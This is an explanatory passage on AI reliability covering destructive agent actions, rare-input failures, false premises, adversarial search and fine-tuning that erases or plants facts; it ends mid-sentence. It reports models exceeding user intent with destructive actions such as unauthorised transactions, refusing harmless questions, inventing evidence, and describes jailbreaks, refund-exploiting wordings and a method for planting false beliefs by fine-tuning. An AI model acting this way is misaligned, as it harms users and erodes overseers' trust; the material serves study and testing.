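Developers now test for this kind of damage. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to undo its own changes after long coding sessions while leaving the user's work alone, and reports that it does this much better than earlier models. But in coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement in the next major model. In simulated office and browsing work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol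 to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. It also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in such tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

Better models make these accidents rarer, but the application is what runs each call, so it can refuse dangerous ones. If an airline caps automatic refunds at $200, its assistant can't issue one for $2,000, even if the model enters that amount. The application can also hold deletions and large payments until a person approves them. Approval takes time, and people may stop reading the requests if there are too many, so it makes sense to reserve it for actions that are hard to undo.

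## Why do odd and hostile inputs expose errors that ordinary use hides?

Even if an airline limits what its assistant's tool calls can do, it can't control what passengers type. Most messages resemble thousands of others, but a few contain a garbled booking code, a misremembered refund rule, or a deliberate attempt to get money the airline doesn't owe. A test built from typical messages will include few of these, so an assistant can pass it and still fail in its first week of use.

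### Average, repeated and worst-case reliability

Average accuracy is the share of right answers on a set of typical questions. Consistency is the chance that a model gets the same question right every time someone asks it. Worst-case performance is how well the model does on the most damaging input a determined person can find.

A model with high average accuracy can still make many errors. If it is right 99.9% of the time and its errors are random, it has about a 90% chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A service that handles 100 million questions a day with an error rate of one in 10,000 gives 10,000 wrong answers a day.

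The average also hides how the errors are distributed. Two models can each get 99.9% of answers right, but one may fail at random on any question, once in a thousand attempts, while the other always fails on the same 0.1% of questions and never on the rest.

| Measure | Random slips | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 100 right answers to a randomly chosen question | 90% | 99.9% |
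| Accuracy on the worst question | 99.9% | 0% |

Asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the random slips to about three errors in a million. It doesn't help with the blind spots, because the model fails those questions every time. Repeating typical questions would even make the model with blind spots look better, until somebody happened to ask one of the questions it always fails.

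### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Real models have both problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured them with 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Google DeepMind released the test on 24 November 2026.

The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or parts of a picture. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question, without tools, and used the results to estimate how often a model would get several attempts right in a row.

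| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | Four attempts at each of four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single attempt, but by 29.4 points when all 16 attempts have to be right. A few of Claude's failures are refusals of harmless questions. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise its strictest score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

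If errors were independent, a model with 97.8% accuracy would answer correctly on all 16 attempts only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because its errors fall mostly on the same few questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

These scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel of five to seven had failed it and at least three of four people had solved the original. This selection favoured people over the models. Even so, people got only 90.8% of the originals right, below the single-attempt accuracy of the top 12 models. Nobody tested whether a person would get all 16 attempts right.

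About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects that partly overlap. Extra thinking did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high increased its strictest score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

### Letters inside tokens

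The best-known easy question that models got wrong is how many r's are in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that the model receives tokens, perhaps "straw" and "berry", instead of letters. The same explanation applies to counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) includes a short proof that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens, here 1 + 2 = 3. A model could therefore count correctly if it had learned the letters in each token and could add the counts.

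Some models seem to have learned a lot about the letters in words without using it to count them. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to count letters in a single step. The right count was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states and found information about letter counts in the early and middle layers. They also swapped internal states between pairs of prompts, and traced part of the failure to components in the last layers that lowered the probability of the right count.

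Newer models have largely stopped miscounting letters, because they can spell a word out before counting. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared models on ten practical tasks that also depend on individual characters. The table gives the share of correct results for five of these tasks and the average number of tokens used.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Tokens, GPT-4 | Tokens, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
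| Hide the right digits of a phone, card or identity number | 59% | 98% | 239 | 2,579 |
| Read a map of the game Sokoban made of text symbols | 48% | 98% | 44 | 891 |
| Restore text in which look-alike symbols replace letters | 79% | 91% | 328 | 7,694 |
| Encode or decode a cipher | 25% | 40% | 554 | 10,103 |
| Line up the columns of a text table | 21% | 36% | 418 | 9,981 |

GPT-5 improved on all five tasks, but it used 11 to 24 times as many tokens. The gain depends on how much reasoning the model can do. The smaller o4-mini found diagonal lines of five stones in a text drawing of a board game 97% of the time at its high effort setting and 42% at its low one. A company that lowers the effort setting to save money may bring back errors it had stopped testing for.

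A correct answer to the famous question is also weak evidence that a model can answer similar ones. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 leading chatbots could count the r's in "strawberry" but still made errors when the question changed slightly, for example when the word was misspelled with an extra r. It also presents signs that developers had trained models on the exact question. These examples are hand-picked, and the models are a year old. On the mathematical and rule-following questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which include reversing and editing strings of letters, the five best models of late 2026 answered 92–98% of questions correctly on all 16 attempts.

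### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Training improves the model's predictions on the training text, but there is no guarantee that they will stay accurate on very different text.

Garbled text and unusual formats are mild cases, and in the table above GPT-5 handled some much better than others. It scored only 40% on ciphers, but its encoded or decoded text was on average 96% similar to the right answer, so most failures were probably a few wrong characters in a long string. Such errors would matter in a booking code, though not in a message to a friend.

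Changes in the world after training cause a different problem, because the question can look ordinary. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. In one question, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. The law used to require a written objection, so the email would have been invalid, but a new version that took effect on 1 January 2025 allows email.

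Without access to documents, the models did very badly on laws that had changed after their training. Web search helped unevenly, partly because it led models to use the newest version of a law even when an older one applied. For example, in March 2017 German police could not order a blood test for a suspected drunk driver on their own authority if a judge was available, but a change that August allowed it. The researchers got much better results by working out the date of the events and retrieving only the version of the law in force then.

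A newer model only moves the cutoff forward, and the same problem starts again with the next amendment.

### Questions with a mistake built in

A passenger might ask, "Which form do I need to claim the bereavement discount after my flight?" The passenger wrongly assumes that a late claim is possible. Naming a form is a natural continuation, and it confirms the mistake without stating it.

Such questions are common. According to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), about a quarter of the questions in a dataset from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum rest on a false assumption. People may well go to that forum because something puzzles them, so the share could be lower among an airline's customers.

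Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of insistence, from simply asking about the claim to demanding an article with evidence for it. Even with thinking on, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. At the strongest level, they failed to challenge 37–70%.

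Thinking made the models somewhat more accurate overall but less likely to take a neutral position, so their wrong answers sounded more certain. The researchers read 240 of these failures and found invented evidence in about 12%, almost always where the user had asked for an article. Some people who ask for a one-sided article know that it is one-sided, so agreement there isn't always a misunderstanding, but invented evidence is harder to excuse. The models date from 2025 and include smaller ones such as GPT-5 Mini, so the best current models may do better.

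*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used four benchmarks to test several methods of making models more suspicious of false premises. Better rejection of false premises consistently lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, mainly because a fact-checking step often rejected true premises that it could not verify. If a quarter of all questions contain a false premise, a method that gains 12 points on those lowers overall accuracy if it loses more than 4 points on the rest. For an airline whose customers mostly have their facts right, an even smaller loss would cancel out the gain.

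### An extra sentence in a sum

Researchers showed in 2023 that adding irrelevant sentences to reasoning problems also made models worse at solving them. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) suggests that an unsupported sentence does more damage when it contains a number the model can use.

Madiraju took school arithmetic problems and added questions that the problems didn't give enough information to answer. In one, Jones has 14 items, and the model has to find their total value in dollars. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information, but when it began with a hypothetical selling price of $3 per item, the model answered $42.

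Across four open models, 67–92% of replies noted that information was missing when the added sentence was useless, compared with 47–84% when it supplied a number. Even when the sentence was useless, the models still gave an answer in 19–47% of cases.

Madiraju acknowledges that the $42 answer may be reasonable. If a user says the price is $3, most people would accept that. Accepting the number is riskier when it comes from a search result or a faulty tool. In a further test on one small model, Madiraju changed a number late in a worked solution. The model usually accepted the wrong number and reached the right final answer only 34.5% of the time, compared with 97.9% when the number was missing and the model had to recalculate it.

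Telling the same small model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject cut its accuracy on solvable problems from 60.8% to 39.2%. The gap between useful and useless sentences was smaller in the larger models, so it may be smaller still in the leading ones. Madiraju didn't test any of those, and the largest model in these experiments has 26 billion parameters.

### Wording and layout

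*Humanity's First Exam* has groups of four questions. Among the top 12 models, in 61–85% of the groups where a model made any error, all its errors fell on one question, and it got the other three right on all six attempts. These errors mostly don't fit a missing skill, because a model that lacked a skill would tend to fail every question that needs it.

The originals were about as hard as the variants, so the models had not simply learned one standard wording. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question accounted for 78 failed attempts, and the other three together for 11.

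Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that models need to be more robust to surface changes. That is probably right for some groups, but a variant may also be harder in a way its designers didn't notice. For example, a new picture might hide one object behind another. People answered only the originals, so the test can't show whether the variants that are hard for models are also hard for people.

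Familiar wording also causes errors. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given or accepted a false premise. A riddle whose key condition has changed looks almost the same as the original, so the textbook answer is a very likely continuation.

A company therefore can't conclude much from one successful test question. An airline that has tested "Can I change my flight?" should also test versions where the dates are in a table, the request comes in the middle of a complaint, or the city is misspelled.

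### Why searching finds what random testing misses

The expected number of failures in a random test is the number of questions multiplied by the failure rate. If the rate is one in 10,000, a tester who asks 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of finding no failures. The tester would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A person looking for failures tries an unusual question, notices that the answer is slightly off, and changes the question further in the same direction. Each attempt guides the next, so a few dozen may be enough to reach an input that random testing would almost never include. Many people can also search at once. Google DeepMind opened a three-week public contest alongside its benchmark, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

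Hostile users search in the same way for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model processes).

A search can show that a failure exists but not how often it will occur. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, try to find failures and estimate how often they occur. Their method starts with random prompts and ranks the replies by severity, such as how far the model runs on. It keeps the worst replies, say a tenth, and generates new prompts similar to the ones that produced them, then repeats this with a stricter cut-off. If each round keeps a tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The method can need as few as 200 prompts.

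The resulting probability applies only to the artificial prompts the method draws from, which are strings of tokens and not messages from real users. It can show which of two models is more prone to a rare failure on those prompts, but an airline couldn't use it to predict how many of next month's conversations will go wrong.

### Do these failures matter in everyday use?

Some people think that adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, greatly exaggerate the risks of everyday use. Screenshots of failures support this view. If a million people try a trick question and the model is wrong one time in a thousand, a thousand people have a wrong answer to post, while the rest have little reason to post theirs. Screenshots also keep circulating long after a developer has fixed the problem. Even Hou and colleagues, who built a test around individual characters, accept that people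 rarely need a chatbot to count letters.

Others reply that rare inputs are certain to occur once anyone can use a system. Eshra and colleagues cite a forecast by researchers at Anthropic that behaviour too rare to notice in testing may matter at the scale of real use. Some users also have a reason to look for failures. If one wording makes an airline's assistant grant refunds it shouldn't, the customer who finds it can use it again and tell others. Last month's error rate then doesn't predict this month's losses, because the inputs have changed.

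The critics are right about rates. Nobody should choose between two models because one of them failed a riddle on social media, since the one that failed might be more accurate overall. But their argument doesn't help much where a single failure is expensive and users profit from finding it, because the worst case then matters more than the average. When someone shares such a failure, it makes sense for the company to add it and several variants to its own tests.

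Odd failures can show what a model hasn't learned, which is another reason to take them seriously, but often the model has the skill and applies it unreliably. The letter-counting models held information about the right count that they failed to use, and the leading models usually got three of four variants right every time. Unreliable skills still cause trouble for the airline, but more thinking time or a second check may help.

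### When a narrow task helps

A narrow task can remove most odd inputs before they reach the model. Suppose the airline replaces its chat box with a form that offers 40 fare types, five reasons for cancelling and a yes-or-no question about insurance. Passengers can then submit only 400 combinations, so the airline can test them all and measure both average and worst-case performance.

Restricting the output doesn't reduce the variety of inputs that could cause an error. Passengers can still write anything to the system that sorts messages into twelve queues. They may describe two problems at once, use another language or add "URGENT, SAFETY ISSUE" to a request for a window seat.

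Inputs can change even when the subject is narrow. German tenancy law is a small field, yet one amendment reversed the right answer to the question about the tenant's email. The same can happen to the airline if it adds a fare type or starts flying to a country with different refund rules. Users also adapt, as spammers do when a filter starts to catch them.

Even when a system accepts open-ended input, unusual messages are easier to recognise if its task is narrow. A general chatbot has to attempt a poem, a tax question and a page of code, but a refund assistant can decline all three or send them to a person. This only works if the system recognises unusual messages reliably, and the most dangerous ones may look like ordinary refund requests.

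## What happens to old knowledge when a model is fine-tuned on new facts?

When the airline adds a fare type or changes a refund rule, it could train the change into the model's weights instead of supplying it through retrieval. Developers often add facts this way unintentionally, because the example answers they use for fine-tuning contain facts the model hasn't learned. In controlled tests, small models learn thousands of new facts through fine-tuning, but they then get some questions wrong that they previously answered correctly.

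### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Researchers had long suspected that training a model on answers that go beyond what it knows teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. To find which facts were new to the model, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 answers drawn at random.

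| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The likeliest answer is always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | The likeliest answer is right with some sets of examples | 23% |
| Weakly known | The likeliest answer is never right, but a random draw sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

The questions came from Wikidata, a public database, and asked things like who founded an organisation or where a place is. The label "unknown" is slightly misleading, since Calderon and colleagues found that models store many facts they fail to recall. But it predicted the results well. Even after fine-tuning, the model got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

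Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and a larger share of unknown facts meant lower accuracy on the test. A simple formula fits the results:

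accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Accuracy is in per cent, and both kinds of example are measured as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all the unknown examples should lower accuracy by about 4 points (8.3 × 0.5). Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage was worse than this average for the facts the model knew best. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming founders.

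In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per hundred test questions, while right answers fell from 43 to about 36. Training past that point no longer made the answers less accurate, though the model abstained slightly more often.

### Forgetting begins when the new facts sink in

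Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt this experiment with open models to find out why fine-tuning encourages hallucinations. They use "hallucination" narrowly to mean a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and they treat this loss of knowledge as a kind of forgetting.

The main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts of four types, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book. A test on other highly known facts, held out of training, measured what happened to its old knowledge.

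In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, then levelled off once it had learned them. When the training set contained only known facts, held-out accuracy stayed stable, ending at about 96%, so the damage comes from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

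Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, ended 11–12 points below the versions trained only on known facts. Losses were larger for less secure knowledge. The small model's accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained only some of the weights. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. Earlier research suggests that these feed-forward parts store much of a model's factual knowledge.

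| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known training facts right | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with only known facts in training | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

With attention-only training, the model learned how to answer the questions but learned almost none of the new facts, and it kept the old ones. Training part of the feed-forward weights gave intermediate results, with 24% of the new facts learned and 88% of the held-out facts right. Forgetting therefore broadly depends on how much new material the model learns, whichever weights change. An appendix to the paper states that training all the attention weights is not enough to prevent forgetting, which contradicts the 93.1% in the table, so developers should check this on their own models.

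### Habit, capacity or interference?

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations. The model may learn to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact, because every training example rewards an answer. It may run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or the new facts may interfere with old facts about similar things, because a network represents similar names in similar ways.

To separate these explanations, they invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on either kind should do similar damage if habit is the cause, but if capacity is the cause, the damage should depend on how many facts the model learned, whatever the names.

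The model learned every invented fact, whether the places had name-like labels or random identifiers. Held-out accuracy fell by 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, however many there were. Replacing the countries with invented names or random labels made little difference, so the drop depends on the resemblance between the places.

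Another test with 10,000 places varied the degree of resemblance. The similarity scores come from the model before fine-tuning and have a maximum of 1.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
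| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Limited capacity does not easily explain these results, at least at this scale, because the model stored a million extra facts with very little loss of old knowledge. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches a habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess a country whenever it sees something that looks like a place name, without doing the same for random identifiers, which are easy to distinguish from place names. The experiment also tests only questions the model used to answer correctly, and a habit of guessing would probably do the most damage on questions the model could never answer and should decline.

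Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found signs of such a habit. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 2,079 real requests and replies, including 302 refusals, and varied which factual claims they kept in the other replies. They then asked the model for biographies of 500 people.

| Share of training claims the model already knew | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
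|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 39% |

The number of refusals in training was the same each time, so training on the unknown claims themselves seems to have made the model answer regardless. Going from half unknown to entirely unknown changed little, so the effect was not proportional. The replies also contained fewer claims when a larger share of them was unknown, which may have affected the result.

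Both explanations may be right, but for different errors. Interference explains well why a model that used to place Milan in Italy no longer does. When a model invents a biography of someone it has no information about, habit seems a better explanation.

### How learning about one place can move another

Kaplan and colleagues use a simplified model of memory to explain why similar names matter. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The network uses the key to give every possible answer a score, and the highest score wins. Training on a new fact raises the new answer's score for the new key. Keys overlap, so it also raises that answer's score for similar subjects:

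change in Greece's score for Milan = push towards Greece × overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan

Suppose that for Milan, a model scores "Italy" 0.3 higher than "Greece", and that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" gives "Greece" a push of 0.5. If the keys for Milan and Bergadena overlap by 0.7, "Greece" gains 0.35 for Milan and overtakes "Italy". The model now places Milan in Greece, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned Milan. If the new place is instead called Loc_fcfb46ee and the overlap is 0.05, "Greece" gains only 0.025 and the model still places Milan in Italy.

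In practice, thousands of new facts push towards different countries, and the pushes partly cancel out. According to the model, the risk of forgetting an old fact rises with

η × √(M × mean squared overlap ÷ d) ÷ m

Here M is the number of new facts, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), d is the length of a key, and m is the lead of the right answer. Increasing the number of new facts from a thousand to a million makes their combined push about 32 times as strong. A fact with a small lead is easier to dislodge, which fits the larger losses among facts the model only sometimes recalled.

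The formula works less well with the measured similarities. Random identifiers scored 0.45, not 0.05, so a million of them should do far more damage (10⁶ × 0.45² ≈ 200,000) than 10,000 name-like places (10⁴ × 0.71² ≈ 5,000). In the experiments they did less, with a loss of about 4 points compared with about 10 for the places. The similarity score may overstate the overlap that matters, perhaps because all keys have something in common. The derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, which was not true in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues offer the model only as a guide to which facts are most at risk, not to how many will be lost.

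### Are the old facts gone?

A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its score on a general trivia quiz fell from 65% to 44%, but it could still pick the right answers from a list about as well as before.

They then examined 300 quiz answers that had gone from right to wrong. Of these, 77% were marked wrong because they were too long or in the wrong format for the automatic marking. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a change in how the model answered.

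Question format can't explain the loss of old knowledge in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, because the training and test questions had the same form, and a model trained only on known facts kept its accuracy. But Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may block the recall of a fact without erasing it. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped with such recall failures. The models in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment answered without thinking, so a reasoning model might lose fewer facts.

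A passenger gets the wrong answer in either case. The difference matters to the developer, who may be able to fix a recall problem with a better prompt but would have to teach the model an erased fact again.

### Adding facts without losing others

If the model doesn't need the new facts, the simplest remedies are to remove them from the training set, stop training early, or freeze everything except the attention weights. If it does need them, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to an earlier version of itself.

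They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and keep a frozen copy of it as the teacher. They then continue training the original model, the student, on known and new facts with this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = task loss + λ × τ² × KL(teacher's probabilities at temperature τ ‖ student's probabilities at temperature τ)

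The task loss is the usual penalty for giving the right next token a low probability. KL measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's, averaged over the tokens in the batch. The weight λ, here 1, sets how strongly the loss penalizes that difference. The temperature τ, here 0.5, gives the most likely tokens more weight.

Suppose the teacher's probabilities for the country of Bergadena are 60% for Italy, 36% for Spain and 4% for Greece, and the training answer is Greece. With λ and τ both at 1, the best compromise is halfway between the teacher's probabilities and the training answer, or 52% for Greece, 30% for Italy and 18% for Spain. Greece is now the most likely answer, but training no longer pushes its probability towards 100%. Other values of τ change these numbers.

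The table compares this method with others on the same 16,000 facts.

| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty for moving the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA | about 95% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

LoRA preserves old knowledge less well than its small number of trained weights might suggest. A penalty on the weights also helps little, because it limits the size of the change regardless of which old facts the change affects. Self-distillation instead limits changes in the model's answers. Only the likely tokens seem to matter, since matching the teacher on its 76 most likely tokens worked as well as matching it on the whole vocabulary, while matching it on 76 random tokens did not help.

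Self-distillation takes more computation than standard fine-tuning because the teacher also has to process the training text, and pulling the model strongly towards the teacher slows the learning of new facts. Across more than 1,200 training runs, *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning learned the new task best in most cases. Most versions of self-distillation learned less but kept more of the model's other abilities.

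Self-distillation also protects mainly the kind of text it is applied to. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) taught three models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters new facts from biomedical articles and engineering documents. The training answers were short, and the models began to answer everything briefly. When asked for a letter to a friend about voting, one model wrote a single sentence.

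After standard fine-tuning on new facts, scores on five general tests fell by an average of 28.1 points. Keeping the model close to its earlier version on the new-fact answers reduced the loss only to 20.6 points. Keeping it close on replies it had given to general requests before fine-tuning reduced the loss to 2.4 points, and the models learned about as many new facts as with standard fine-tuning. The first method may have worked so well for Kaplan and colleagues because their held-out questions looked just like their training questions.

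### Does this happen with ordinary training data?

Few developers train a model on thousands of isolated facts about places. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies in which facts appear only in passing. They trained the small Qwen model for five passes over these examples and tested it on 229 facts it had known well before fine-tuning.

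Before training, the model got about 82% of these questions right. Afterward, it got 79.5% right with standard fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. Self-distillation got 13 more questions right than standard fine-tuning. In a separate test of reply quality, self-distillation did about as well as standard fine-tuning, and attention-only training did slightly worse, though repeat tests of the unchanged model varied by up to 2 points.

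Standard fine-tuning reached 86.9% accuracy on the facts after three passes, the highest of any run. Stopping there would have protected the facts at least as well as either remedy, without a teacher or frozen weights. But reply quality peaked one pass later, when accuracy on the facts had already dropped to 80.3%.

The evidence for interference comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, tested on short questions with one right answer. The main experiments also trained for dozens of passes over the data, far longer than the Alpaca test. The leading models of late 2026 are much larger and can think before answering. They may well lose less old knowledge, but these experiments can't show how much less.

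Becker and colleagues offer some evidence on longer answers. Their method breaks each training reply into separate claims, asks the model several questions about each one and deletes the claims the model can't recall consistently. On the 500 biographies, 56% of the model's claims were supported, compared with 36% after standard fine-tuning, but it refused 252 of the requests, up from 4.

| | Standard fine-tuning | Unknown claims removed |
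|---|---|---|
| Biographies, supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Biographies, unsupported claims | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Wider range of subjects, supported claims | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| Wider range of subjects, unsupported claims | about 2,500 | about 1,200 |

The trade-off looks good for biographies, where the model dropped nearly three unsupported claims for each supported one. On the wider range of subjects, including places and technology, it dropped more supported claims than unsupported ones. A hospital might still accept that loss, but many other users would find the model less useful.

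A model's own text may be better training material than an expert's. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on text it had generated and judged to be true reduced hallucination more than fine-tuning it on correct facts from outside sources. This fits a hypothesis in *MixSD* (2026) that forgetting comes from training on words to which the model assigns low probability.

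### False claims in the training data

Suppose the airline puts its old refund policies into the training set and marks each one "no longer valid". A model may learn the old rules despite the label.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deeply fine-tuning can plant a false fact. For each of 24 false facts, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook pages. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

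A fact counted as believed to the extent that the model used it in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally as it does true statements. Most of the plausible false facts did well on these tests. For example, the model trained on a false temperature for baking cakes could use that temperature in code for a smart oven. Models usually kept to the false version even when the prompt told them they had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense.

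Fine-tuning instilled blatant falsehoods less firmly than subtler ones. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The warning about false training came in the prompt, after the model had learned the claim. A disclaimer inside the documents might not prevent the learning either, because training rewards the model for predicting every sentence in a document, including the disclaimer. The model could learn the disclaimer without discounting the rest.

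The models also mentioned the planted facts when nobody had asked about them. One model, trained on false trial results for the drug Relyvrio, included those results in its advice for a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made this less common.

Fine-tuning doesn't always erase the true version of a fact. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measured how strongly a fine-tuned Qwen model still favoured the truth internally. For some facts, it still favoured the truth strongly even though it always answered with the false version. Models that did this also behaved worse in other ways.

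The airline would therefore be safer leaving its old policies out of the training set than relying on labels. If staff still need to look up the 2023 rules, retrieval can supply the old policy, with its dates, only when a question calls for it.

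## When does fine-tuning on one task reduce errors in production?

Fine-tuning may be a good way to train a model to sort messages into twelve queues, though it is a risky way to teach the airline's assistant a new refund rule. In results published by several companies for narrow jobs like sorting, fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters or fewer made far fewer errors than similar models without fine-tuning. Where a company already used a larger general-purpose model for the job, accuracy improved only slightly, and the main gains were in speed and cost.

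### Turning requests into workflows

One software platform lets office workers automate chores by describing them. For example, a user can ask for a daily email with the weather forecast, and a model writes a short program that sets a timer, calls a weather service and sends the email. The platform first used GPT-4 and retrieved similar examples to include in the prompt. This system was slow and often mishandled programs with conditions or nested steps.

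Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026), in *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*, describe its replacement, a version of the open model Mistral 7B fine-tuned with LoRA on 68,000 pairs of requests and programs. Experts put together about 22,000 of the pairs. The other programs came from the live platform, and GPT-4 wrote a plausible request for each.

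They tested the models on 1,000 more requests. One measure was the share of programs that the platform's software could not read, which leave the user with nothing. The other compares the generated program with the correct one:

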